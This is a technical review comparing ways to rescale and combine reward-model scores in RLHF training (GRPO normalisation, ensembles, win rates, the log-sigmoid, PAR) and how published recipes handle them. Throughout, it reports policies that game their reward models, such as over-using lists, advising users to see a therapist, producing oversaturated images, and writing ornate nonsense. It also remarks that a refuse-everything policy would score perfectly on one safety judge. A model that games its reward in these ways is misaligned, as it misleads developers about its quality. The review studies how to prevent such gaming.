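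Two choices in the experiment's design limit what it shows. Training lasted only 20 update steps, which the researchers found sufficient "without triggering reward over-optimization". Errors that a policy learns to exploit do most of their damage later in training, so the experiment shows that cleaner labels improve early training but not whether they delay over-optimization. The judge also counts any refusal as safe, and all the test prompts ask for something harmful, so a policy that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

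#### Adding the strength of each preference

A single comparison records which response someone preferred but not how strongly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add the missing information from side signals, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly someone answered. They sort a small set of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and train the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. If the set contains two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, and the first preference is stronger, the model assigns this order the probability

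e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) · e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero at the end of the list, which pushes both gaps to be positive. With only one comparison in the set, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Only the order of the signals matters, so if the method sorts each annotator's comparisons separately, one annotator taking twice as long as another doesn't affect the result.

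The researchers ran three kinds of simulation, one with error-free choices and two in which about 8% of the choices were wrong. In these simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to perform equally well, averaged over 100 runs. On MultiPref, a dataset with four human labels per comparison, using agreement between annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points over 30 runs. Using response times didn't help, and the gain from using annotators' own statements of preference strength could have been due to chance.

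Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies only on control tasks, three with simulated robots and one with a car merging onto a highway. The reward models learned from 4,000 comparisons, and the strength signal was the exact difference in true reward. The policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error. Because an exact signal is the most favourable case, these runs provide little evidence of how the method would handle noisy signals in RLHF. The researchers leave policy training for language models to future work.

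### Allowing for doubt during policy training

Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and reduce the influence of scores that look unreliable. *SignCert-PO* (April 2026) gives less weight to responses whose advantage changes sign under small changes to the reward model. This is more likely for responses that score close to the group mean. In the blue-sky example, explanation A scores 0.7 above the group mean and B only 0.1. If score noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise in an advantage has a standard deviation of 0.26 in a group of four, so B's advantage has the wrong sign about 35% of the time and A's about 0.4% of the time.

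Without division by the standard deviation, ignoring B would change little because its advantage is already small. Ignoring such answers is more useful for near-ties under GRPO, where the division turns small reward differences into full-sized advantages. It does not protect against confident errors, such as overrating a flattering answer by 3 points, because a small change to the reward model would not flip the sign of that answer's advantage.

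An ensemble is a broader test of reliability. Developers train several reward models on the same data, usually with different random seeds, and combine their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation between the models. Suppose five models give a strange response scores of 3.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean is 0.8, the lowest score is 0.1, and the mean minus one standard deviation is −0.3. A response that all five models score at 0.7 ranks below the strange one by the mean, but above it by the other two, more cautious rules.

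Preference data don't determine the constant offset in a reward model's scores, and this can make these rules unreliable. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 5 points below the others', the lowest score nearly always comes from that model, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model. The offset also inflates the standard deviation between models, making it a poor measure of real disagreement. Subtracting each model's group mean before combining the scores avoids both problems. Differences in scale need a separate adjustment.

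Experiments partly support the use of ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold reward and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the training labels. With or without the flips, cautious rules for combining the reward models' scores nearly eliminated the late decline in gold reward under best-of-N selection. With PPO, these rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without hurting performance.

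*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members differed in the random seed of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Members that differed only in later training agreed too often. But policies still learned to exploit even the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response, and penalizing disagreement doesn't help when every model makes the same error.

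## Which ways of rescaling scores work: the comparisons

Correcting for noise requires an estimate of how often or how badly the reward model errs. Rescaling is simpler because a formula turns each score into a reward and the rest of the program stays the same. Some formulas divide the scores by a measured spread, and others flatten them at the top, so that raising an already high score adds little reward.

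In 2023, developers still treated reward scaling and clipping as two of PPO's many implementation details. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared ways of implementing PPO, combined the useful ones into a version called PPO-max, and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They concluded that stable training depends mainly on limiting how far the policy moves. They also found that response length, KL divergence and perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) are better warning signs of trouble than the reward. Later papers compare specific rescaling formulas.

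### With and without the group's standard deviation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used a learned grader to test GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation. They trained one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy with the division and another without it. Both were trained on 10,000 real user requests, with eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model, scored the responses.

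The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model (here GPT-4o) compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 31.9% before training, 48.74% after training with the division and 52.57% after training without it.

The researchers repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favour variety. These multiply the score by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a response differs from the rest of its group, either in wording or, according to a trained classifier, in meaning. The table also gives the number of distinct answers each policy produced when asked the same question repeatedly.

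| Reward | Win rate with division | Win rate without | Distinct answers with division | Distinct answers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48.74% | 52.57% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Score times difference in wording | 48.48% | 53.82% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Score times difference in meaning | 51.64% | 55.15% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Dropping the division helped in every row, but results were mixed on a second benchmark, which covers creative writing. There, it raised the win rate for the score alone from 61.1% to 68.1%, with error ranges that barely overlap, but slightly lowered the win rate for the reward in the last row, from 69.7% to 68.8%. Each method had only one training run, so the error ranges don't include variation between runs.

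Li and colleagues attribute the result to noise, because the division enlarges errors in groups whose responses are nearly equal in quality. They report that the division made little difference with exact pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics problems, as this explanation predicts. But the two settings also differ in the policy, the task and the shape of the rewards. Removing the division also gives more weight to prompts whose responses differ widely, even with a perfect grader, and those may be the best prompts to learn from. Repeating the first comparison with a gold reward in training would distinguish between the two explanations.

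The researchers multiply each response's reward score by its variety factor, because adding the two would require putting them on a common scale. But multiplication makes the ranking depend on the arbitrary offset of the scores. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and their variety factors are 0.5 and 1. They tie, because both products are 1. If the reward model had given every response to this prompt 4 points more, the products would be 3 and 5, and the more unusual response would rank higher. With 4 points less, they would be −1 and −3, and it would rank lower. Subtracting the group mean afterwards doesn't help, because multiplication has already turned the offset into a bonus or penalty that differs between responses.

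Li and colleagues also tried the safer method of standardising the score and the variety measure separately and then adding them. This gave a win rate of 53.17%, compared with 55.15% for multiplying them, and the two methods did about equally well on creative writing and on variety. Multiplication therefore did no visible harm with this grader, but it might with a grader whose scores are at a different level.

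### Group statistics and batch statistics

A program can keep the division but use one standard deviation for the whole batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several such choices in a single program because earlier papers had made opposite recommendations. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. An exact checker supplied all the rewards, so the runs did not directly test learned scores.

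When correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, rescaling with the group's mean and standard deviation gave steadier training and higher final accuracy than rescaling with the batch's. Training often collapsed with batch statistics when the rewards in a batch were very uneven. Batch statistics worked well with rewards of 1 and −1, and the researchers concluded that they suit rewards on a larger scale.

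The formula contradicts that conclusion. The new reward is 2r − 1, where r is the old one. Its batch mean is 2 · mean − 1 and its standard deviation is twice the old one, so the advantage is

[(2r − 1) − (2 · mean − 1)] / (2 · std) = (r − mean) / std,

exactly as before. The different outcomes must have another cause, such as chance or some part of the program that uses the rewards outside this formula. If it was chance, then differences of this size between two training curves are weak evidence for any of the paper's other recommendations.

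In another test, Liu and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. This made training more stable on easy problems and changed little on hard ones. Their explanation is that the policy soon solves nearly all the easy problems, so the standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it enlarges the updates.

The combination they recommend subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

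A = (r − group mean) / batch std.

For both model sizes, dividing by the batch's standard deviation did better than dividing by each group's own. They attribute this to smaller updates. The variance of a batch equals the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the group means, so the batch's standard deviation is usually the larger divisor. But using the same divisor for every group also leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged, so a prompt whose responses score nearly the same counts for as little, relative to the others, as it does without any division.

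Liu and colleagues' result, like that of Li and colleagues, favours removing the divisor that varies from prompt to prompt. With exact rewards, however, Li and colleagues saw almost no effect from removing it in mathematics, while Liu and colleagues report a clear one, also with Qwen3 models. It is therefore unsettled how much the group's divisor matters without noise.

With a learned grader, the combination should use the standard deviation computed after subtracting the group means. Otherwise the arbitrary offsets between prompts inflate it. In the earlier example with two prompts whose scores lay around 5.1 and −1.3, the standard deviation is 3.2 for the raw scores but only 0.16 for the centred ones, so dividing by the raw standard deviation makes the advantages about 20 times smaller. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel most of a constant factor, but this one changes from batch to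 batch with the prompts' offsets. GRPO's separate KL penalty also doesn't shrink along with the advantages.

### Win rates instead of scores

Another response to near-ties is to discard the sizes of the scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pref-GRPO* for models that generate images. They found that reward models gave very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and that training on these scores led to reward hacking. The images became oversaturated with one grader and unnaturally dark with another, while the scores kept rising. They attribute this to "illusory advantage", which arises when GRPO's division enlarges tiny score differences.

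Its remedy is a second kind of grader, which looks at two images and picks the better one. The reward for image i is its win rate within the group,

w(i) = (number of other images it beats) / (G − 1),

and GRPO then subtracts the mean of the win rates and divides by their standard deviation. On the researchers' own benchmark, the method raised the overall result by 5.84 percentage points, with gains of about 12 points for text inside images and for logical reasoning.

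Win rates do not, however, remove the problem the paper describes. If the grader ranks four images consistently, their win rates are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the images are nearly identical or include a masterpiece and a failure. A grader that can't tell the images apart might contradict itself from pair to pair, which would bring the win rates closer together. In a group of 24, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of 0.10 if the grader picks winners at random, compared with 0.30 if it ranks the images consistently. But dividing by their standard deviation restores the full spread, so win rates would shrink the advantages in near-ties only if the program left that division out.

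Win rates protect against outlying scores. When the reward model overrates explanation D of why the sky is blue by 50 points, GRPO's advantage for A, the best explanation, falls from +1.40 to −0.56. With win rates, D moves to first place and A to second, so A keeps a positive advantage of 0.45, however large the error.

The paper also states that the gradient grows in proportion to one over the group's standard deviation. But the deviations from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation, so the division can amplify noise only to the size of a real signal. For the images to keep getting darker, the grader must consistently prefer dark images, which is a systematic error rather than noise. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the model exploit such an error faster, especially where real differences in quality are small. Much of the improvement may instead come from the pairwise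 grader having fewer such preferences or comparing similar images more reliably. The method changes the grader and the form of the reward together, so the headline gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Flattening the high scores

Dividing by a measure of spread rescales all the scores in a group by the same factor. A curve that flattens at the top instead makes an extra point count for less when a response already scores well. The comparisons have focused on two such curves, the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid.

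Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, whose transform came up in connection with the KL penalty, derive the log-sigmoid from a goal. Suppose the trained policy should produce a response in proportion to

π_ref(y|x) · P(y is good)^(1/β).

At β = 1, this is the reference model's own distribution, restricted to good responses. The optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β), so the two coincide if the reward r is log P(y is good). It remains to define "good". They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response with score s_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(s − s_ref), which gives the reward

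r = log σ(s − s_ref).

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use

r = σ(s − s_ref).

This method is called Preference As Reward (PAR) because the reward is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. With several reference responses, PAR averages the probabilities. It resembles a win rate but uses probabilities instead of counting wins, and it compares each response with fixed responses from the starting policy instead of others in the current group.

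The table shows how both curves rescale a score. The slope is the reward the policy gains for each additional point of score.

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Slope | Sigmoid (PAR) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid are almost equally flat far above the reference. Far below it, the sigmoid also flattens, while the log-sigmoid keeps nearly its full slope. When all of a policy's responses to a prompt are bad, improving them therefore raises the reward much more under the log-sigmoid than under PAR, which uses the sigmoid. But the sigmoid limits the damage when the reward model wrongly gives a response an extremely low score.

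PAR needs the reference score for the same reason as the log-sigmoid, to remove the prompt's arbitrary offset.

#### The log-sigmoid against raw scores

Wang and colleagues tested their transform with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The researchers trained policies with many KL coefficients to compare raw and transformed scores at equal distances from the starting policy.

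The transformed scores led to higher win rates at every distance, whether the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons or a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model could share systematic errors with the reward model used in training, but PaLM 2 was not trained on those comparisons in the same way.

They also counted two known forms of reward hacking. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and policies trained on raw harmlessness scores increasingly told users to see a therapist, doctor or other professional. Both were much rarer with the transform. Of two policies matched by KL divergence, the one trained on transformed scores had fewer very high scores and fewer very low ones.

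Neither half of the formula improved results on its own. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid left results unchanged, as expected, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made results worse than using raw scores.

The transform also helps when developers combine scores. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the sum of two log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects. A response that wins 90% of comparisons on both properties has the same raw total as one that wins 45% on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, but with transformed scores and β = 1, the optimal policy favours the first by a factor of 1.8. In the experiments, summing transformed scores worked better than a weighted sum of raw scores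 even when the policy had changed only a little, before reward hacking could have had much effect.

#### Six formulas in one test

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the log-sigmoid and several older formulas. They trained Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.005 on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their reward models ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policies' answers with those of the starting policy.

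The table gives the formulas and the results for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback. In the formulas, μ and sd are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores so far. The percentages are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, and the starting policy's win rate is 50%. The last column shows results for the checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) with the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts.

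| Method | Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | s | 0.10% | 70.48% |
| Mean and deviation | (s − μ) / sd | 0.03% | 69.88% |
| Clipping | s, limited to between μ − sd and μ + sd | 0.00% | 70.55% |
| Min-max | (s − min) / (max − min) | 66.98% | 68.95% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(s − s_ref) | 47.56% | 72.24% |
| PAR | σ(s − s_ref) | 70.81% | 69.43% |

After one pass over the data, training on raw scores had ruined the policy. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. Standardising and clipping did no better. Min-max scaling and PAR preserved most or all of the improvement. The policy trained with the log-sigmoid had fallen slightly below its starting level.

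The last column shows that all six methods, including raw scores, reached about 70% at some point. The differences there are hard to distinguish from chance, since PAR's selected checkpoint did 1.4 points worse on AlpacaEval than its final one. Rescaling therefore made the result depend less on stopping at the right moment but didn't improve the best policy, as the researchers acknowledge. That is useful when a developer has no reliable outside judge to identify the right moment. The researchers also claim in their abstract that PAR leads competing methods by at least 5 percentage points, but in their results it leads min-max scaling by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without length control.

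The experiment was a hard test for raw scores because Fu and colleagues tuned the settings to keep the scores rising throughout training. Those settings are likely to provoke reward hacking and are poorly suited to finding the best policy for each formula.

#### Why clipping failed and min-max scaling didn't

The clipping window moves with the policy, so it doesn't put a fixed limit on scores. If the average score rises from 1 to 6 and the standard deviation stays at 1.5, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 7.5. Clipping stops a response from earning extra reward for scoring far above recent ones, but the policy can still raise scores gradually. In experiments, fixed ceilings reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more.

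Standardising and min-max scaling are both linear at any given moment, so they change the scores' weight relative to the KL penalty but not the scores' relative spacing. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 raises the penalty coefficient β from 0.005 to an effective 0.01. Min-max scaling divides by the distance between the lowest and highest scores so far, which is much larger. If that distance is 20 points, the effective β is 0.1. Fu and colleagues also tried a β of 0.1 with raw scores, and it reduced reward hacking too. Much of the success of min-max scaling may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty, which a developer could set directly.

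Its strength also depends on outliers, because one extremely low or high score widens the range for the rest of the run. These programs subtract 0.01 points for every token beyond 300 before rescaling, so a single 2,000-token response loses 17 points and could set the minimum by itself.

#### Is PAR only a stronger penalty?

PAR also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the score, by an amount that depends on the score. Near a given score, the sigmoid acts like a linear rescaling by its slope, so the effective coefficient is β divided by the slope. With β = 0.005, that coefficient is 0.02 at the reference score, 0.05 two points above it and 0.28 four points above it. The policy can therefore improve quickly at first, but the penalty restrains it more as its scores rise.

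Unlike PAR, a single coefficient can't provide this. PAR and training on raw scores with β = 0.1 reached similar scores, but PAR had the higher win rate throughout. Each method was run once and only one alternative value of β was tried, so a better constant β, or a β that rises during training, might close the gap.

The tests with other curves suggest that the position of the steep part matters more than the bound itself. One of them was

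r = σ(3 · (s − s_ref − 3)),

which also stays between 0 and 1 but is steepest three points above the reference. Its slope there is 0.75, compared with 0.0004 at the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. This curve rewards progress most in a region where the reward model may already be unreliable.

Fu and colleagues also measured where the reward model's scores become unreliable. They compared the predicted chance of beating a reference response with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed well until the prediction reached about 80%, or a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, the predictions kept rising while the win rate fell. PAR's slope drops from 0.25 at the reference score to 0.16 at the 80% threshold. This threshold is specific to these reward models and this judge, and a better reward model might allow a steeper curve.

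The flattening delays reward hacking but can't rule it out. On Gemma2-2B, PAR kept its high win rate through a second epoch, whereas min-max scaling failed. On Llama3-8B with HH-RLHF, PAR held a win rate above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 and then began to decline. The sigmoid always increases, so a response that exploits the reward model still gets a higher reward than one that doesn't exploit it and scores lower. The bound is also loose at this β of 0.005, because the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two responses by up to exp(1/β), or e²⁰⁰. At β = 1, the limit would be about 2.7.

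Fu and colleagues explain the equal best checkpoints by arguing that shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policy. Without a KL penalty, any increasing transform preserves the optimal policy, because the highest-scoring response stays the highest. But that policy is the one that exploits the reward model most. With a penalty, the transform changes the optimal policy. In the paper on the log-sigmoid, for example, a factor of 10 became 1.01 for two excellent responses. A simpler explanation is that all the methods pass through similar good policies early in training and differ in how long they stay near them.

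#### Two verdicts on the log-sigmoid

The two papers disagree less about the log-sigmoid than their conclusions suggest. Fu and colleagues list it among the methods that fail to stop reward hacking. But at the end of their run, it had a win rate of 47.56%, compared with 0.10% for raw scores, and its best checkpoint had the highest win rate of all the methods. Wang and colleagues had also found that it does better than raw scores.

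The KL coefficient, β, probably accounts for much of the difference in emphasis. Fu and colleagues used the same β for every formula, which favours formulas that shrink the scores most. Suppose the starting policy's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2. The log-sigmoid's reference score, set so that 15% of responses exceed it, is then about 2.1 points above the mean, while PAR's reference scores lie around the mean. For a response that scores 6 points above the mean, the slope is about 0.019 for the log-sigmoid and about 0.0025 for PAR with one reference at the mean. At the same β, a further rise in score therefore counts for nearly eight times as much against the KL penalty with the log-sigmoid. A larger β or a lower reference score might have kept training with the log-sigmoid stable for longer.

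Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies at equal KL divergence. Their comparison shows which formula gives the better policy at a given divergence, but not which is safer if a developer picks one coefficient and trains for too long. The two tests also used different policies, reward models and judges, so they don't establish whether the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid is better when each has a suitable coefficient.

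### Does the sigmoid minimise variance?

Fu and colleagues back their choice with a theorem. Let z be the score minus the reference score, and let f be any smooth, strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The theorem says that, of all such functions, the sigmoid gives the gradient estimate

f(z) · ∇ log π(y|x)

the smallest variance. As stated, this is false. The function 0.1 · σ(z) is also smooth, strictly increasing and between 0 and 1. It makes every gradient estimate ten times smaller, so the variance is a hundredth of the sigmoid's.

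The proof in the appendix adds conditions that exclude this example. The function must approach 0 for very low scores and 1 for very high ones, and equal 1/2 at z = 0. The proof also assumes that z has a standard normal distribution and that the functions produce true gradients of similar size. It then replaces the variance with the average of f(z)², which ignores any connection between a response's score and the size of its ∇ log π.

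Even with all of these conditions, the theorem fails. The function σ(z/10), a flatter sigmoid, meets every requirement on f. For a standard normal z, the average of f(z)² is about 0.293 for the sigmoid and 0.251 for the flatter version. Flattening the sigmoid further brings the average closer to 0.25. An asymmetric function can lower it more if it drops quickly towards 0 below the reference and stays near 1/2 for a long way above it. Such functions can bring the average arbitrarily close to 0.125 but never reach it, so no function that meets the requirements minimizes the average.

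The error is in the middle of the proof. The equation derived there requires the best function to bend upwards everywhere, but the solution given is a sigmoid, which bends downwards above its midpoint. The next step is the claim that c = 1 gives the smallest average square among the functions σ(c · z), but that average rises steadily with c.

We would learn little about training even from a correct theorem of this kind. A nearly constant reward has a small average square because it carries almost no information about which response is better. The important quantity is the ratio of signal to noise after subtracting a baseline, and multiplying the reward by 0.1 doesn't change that ratio.

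A companion theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount for later rewards. The experiments use γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. The theorem also assumes that every token's reward lies between 0 and 1, but the KL penalties are unbounded. A simpler argument for limited variance is that the transformed score arrives only once, at the last token, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. Bounded rewards give the critic an easier target, and in the experiments its loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. The loss was smaller partly because it is a squared error and the rewards themselves are smaller.

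### Bounded rewards in GRPO

The results for PAR come from training with PPO. Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO with groups of five and found much less difference between the formulas. Standardising and min-max scaling are both linear, so they can't affect GRPO's advantages, and the scores in those runs rose much as they did with raw scores. PAR did slightly better late in training.

They report no reward hacking with GRPO and attribute this to its normalisation. But the runs don't show that GRPO is immune. The win rate and the scores both fell in the later stages, so training broke down in some way other than exploiting the reward model. In the experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed scores, policies trained with GRPO and a KL penalty did end up with high scores and a low gold reward.

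PAR has a weak effect because dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the flattening. Suppose a policy has improved so much on one prompt that four responses score 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points above the reference.

| Score minus reference | PAR reward | GRPO advantage from PAR | GRPO advantage from raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.9933 | −1.53 | −1.34 |
| 5.5 | 0.9959 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
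| 6.0 | 0.9975 | +0.62 | +0.45 |
| 6.5 | 0.9985 | +1.11 | +1.34 |

PAR compresses the four scores into a range of about 0.005, which should signal that little remains to gain on this prompt. But the standard deviation shrinks too, so dividing by it returns the advantages to full size, with only a small change in their relative spacing. The policy is therefore pushed towards still higher scores almost as hard as with raw scores.

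Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation preserves the flattening. This prompt's advantages are then nearly 70 times smaller than those of a prompt whose four responses have the same spacing but score from 0.75 below the reference to 0.75 above it. The update therefore concentrates on the second prompt, where the policy still has room to improve. Dividing all advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch preserves that ratio. But if every prompt in the batch has reached the flat part of the curve, the shared divisor enlarges all the advantages again. Only the KL penalty can then hold the policy back, provided the program applies it before the division.

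## What published training recipes do with the scores

Developers who train models for release also have to choose a scale for the scores, and some publish their choice. Their reports rarely compare it with an alternative, so a model's success doesn't show that its reward scaling helped. The early recipes, which used PPO with one or two reward models, describe the scaling in the most detail. Each recipe had to set a zero point, a unit, or both.

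### Fixing the zero and the unit

Ziegler and colleagues fixed both by giving the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses sampled from the reference model. Hugging Face's reproduction of the code shows how. The program scores a set of these responses, measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

reward = gain · score + bias, with gain = 1/σ and bias = −μ/σ.

Suppose the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4 (invented numbers). The gain is then 0.25 and the bias −0.625, so a score of 6.5 becomes 1.0 and a score of 0.5 becomes −0.5. Because the reference model never changes, the scale stays the same while the policy improves. Normalisation also keeps the scale the same when the reward model changes. The researchers started each refit of the reward model from a new random last layer, which without normalisation could have changed the spread of the scores and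 therefore the effect of a fixed KL penalty.

The rescaled scores are no longer in units of log odds. In the example, a rescaled gap of 1 corresponds to a raw gap of 4, which predicts a preference of 98% rather than the 73% predicted by a raw gap of 1.

Because normalisation gave the scores a known zero and unit, the researchers could also give malformed texts a fixed score of −1. Story continuations got this score if they had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and summaries got it if they had no line break between tokens 55 and 75. On raw scores, −1 could have rewarded bad form, for example if the average response scored −5. After normalisation, it is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. A very bad text that would otherwise score −2 still gains a point by leaving out the full stop, but the penalty grows as the policy improves, since a text that would have scored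 2 loses 3 points.

Even with normalised scores, the same β didn't always keep the policy at the same distance from the reference model. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β after each batch:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

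If the target KL divergence is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the error term e reaches its limit and the penalty coefficient β grows by 2% per batch, a rate that would double it in 35 batches. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 6 for vivid text and 10 for cheerful text. For summaries, it kept β constant at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

#### Two details in the code

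The 2019 program also whitened the token rewards in each minibatch, but it added the mean back afterwards. If m is the mean and d the standard deviation of the token rewards, a response with T tokens and total reward R ends up with

R/d + T · m · (1 − 1/d).

The second term adds up over the length of the response. With m = 0.02 and d = 0.2, it is −0.08 per token, so 100 extra tokens lower the total reward as much as a 1.6-point drop in score. This was harmless in OpenAI's program, which always sampled the same number of tokens. In a program whose responses vary in length, the same code would add a length penalty or, if the mean reward is negative, a length bonus.

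The other detail is how the optimiser, Adam, is implemented. Adam divides each step by the recent gradient size plus a small constant, which the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow apply differently. Hugging Face found that with the same nominal setting, PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far in the first two epochs, measured by an approximate KL divergence. When a weight's gradients are small compared with the constant, its step is nearly proportional to the gradient, so Adam no longer cancels the scale of the rewards.

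#### InstructGPT and Llama 2

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifts InstructGPT's reward scores but doesn't rescale them. It adds a bias so that example answers written by labellers have an average score of 0, because the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. The differences between scores remain in log odds. Since the bias is the same for every prompt, it doesn't remove the offsets between prompts, so a positive score doesn't mean that a response beats the human example for that prompt.

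The training objective for the final InstructGPT models combined the reward model's score with a KL penalty and a term that rewarded the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. The developers added the pretraining term to keep performance from dropping on standard language benchmarks. Doubling the scores would have halved the relative weight of the KL penalty and the pretraining term.

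For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with outputs between 0 and 1. It used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then applied the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the sigmoid, and whitened the results.

Preference data don't set the zero point of the reward scale, so a threshold of 0.15 has no meaning until someone tests it. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses this threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses.

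Switching between two scores creates a jump at the threshold. Suppose a response to an ordinary prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, its value before whitening drops from 2.2 to −1.8, as the developers presumably wanted. But if the response is useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the same fall raises its value from −2.9 to −1.8, so the less safe response gets the higher value.

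The logit step has the opposite effect to the sigmoid in PAR. It stretches small differences between outputs near 1, so training still strongly rewards the policy for raising scores that are already very high. The developers write that whitening was important for stability and balance with the KL penalty, but give no figures. Their β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

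Until the fourth version of the Llama 2 chat model, the developers used only rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several responses and is then trained on the one with the highest score. Scaling the scores was irrelevant for these early versions because rejection sampling depends only on the order of the scores. The developers later added PPO as a further stage.

The developers also checked whether the policy was exploiting its graders. They scored it with a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. But when they compared the chat model with ChatGPT, their own reward models gave it a larger lead than GPT-4 did. This could be because those reward models shared the training signal's errors, though GPT-4 may also have applied different criteria.

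### Several kinds of grader in one recipe

Newer recipes combine reward models with rule-based checks and language-model judges. In the first large-scale reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, rules checked answers and format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has a later section on the model, its developers left learned reward models out of this stage to prevent reward hacking. A later GRPO stage kept the rules for reasoning and added preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety.

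Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward for general tasks. Rules check requirements such as format. For questions with a reference answer, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response against that answer. This avoids failing correct responses whose wording doesn't fit a rule. For everything else, a reward model trained on human preferences returns a single number.

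*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, combines rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques to teach instruction following. In a GRPO run on this task alone, scores on a separate test rose along with the reward. This suggests that the policy wasn't just exploiting its graders, but it doesn't show which of the three was responsible for the improvement.

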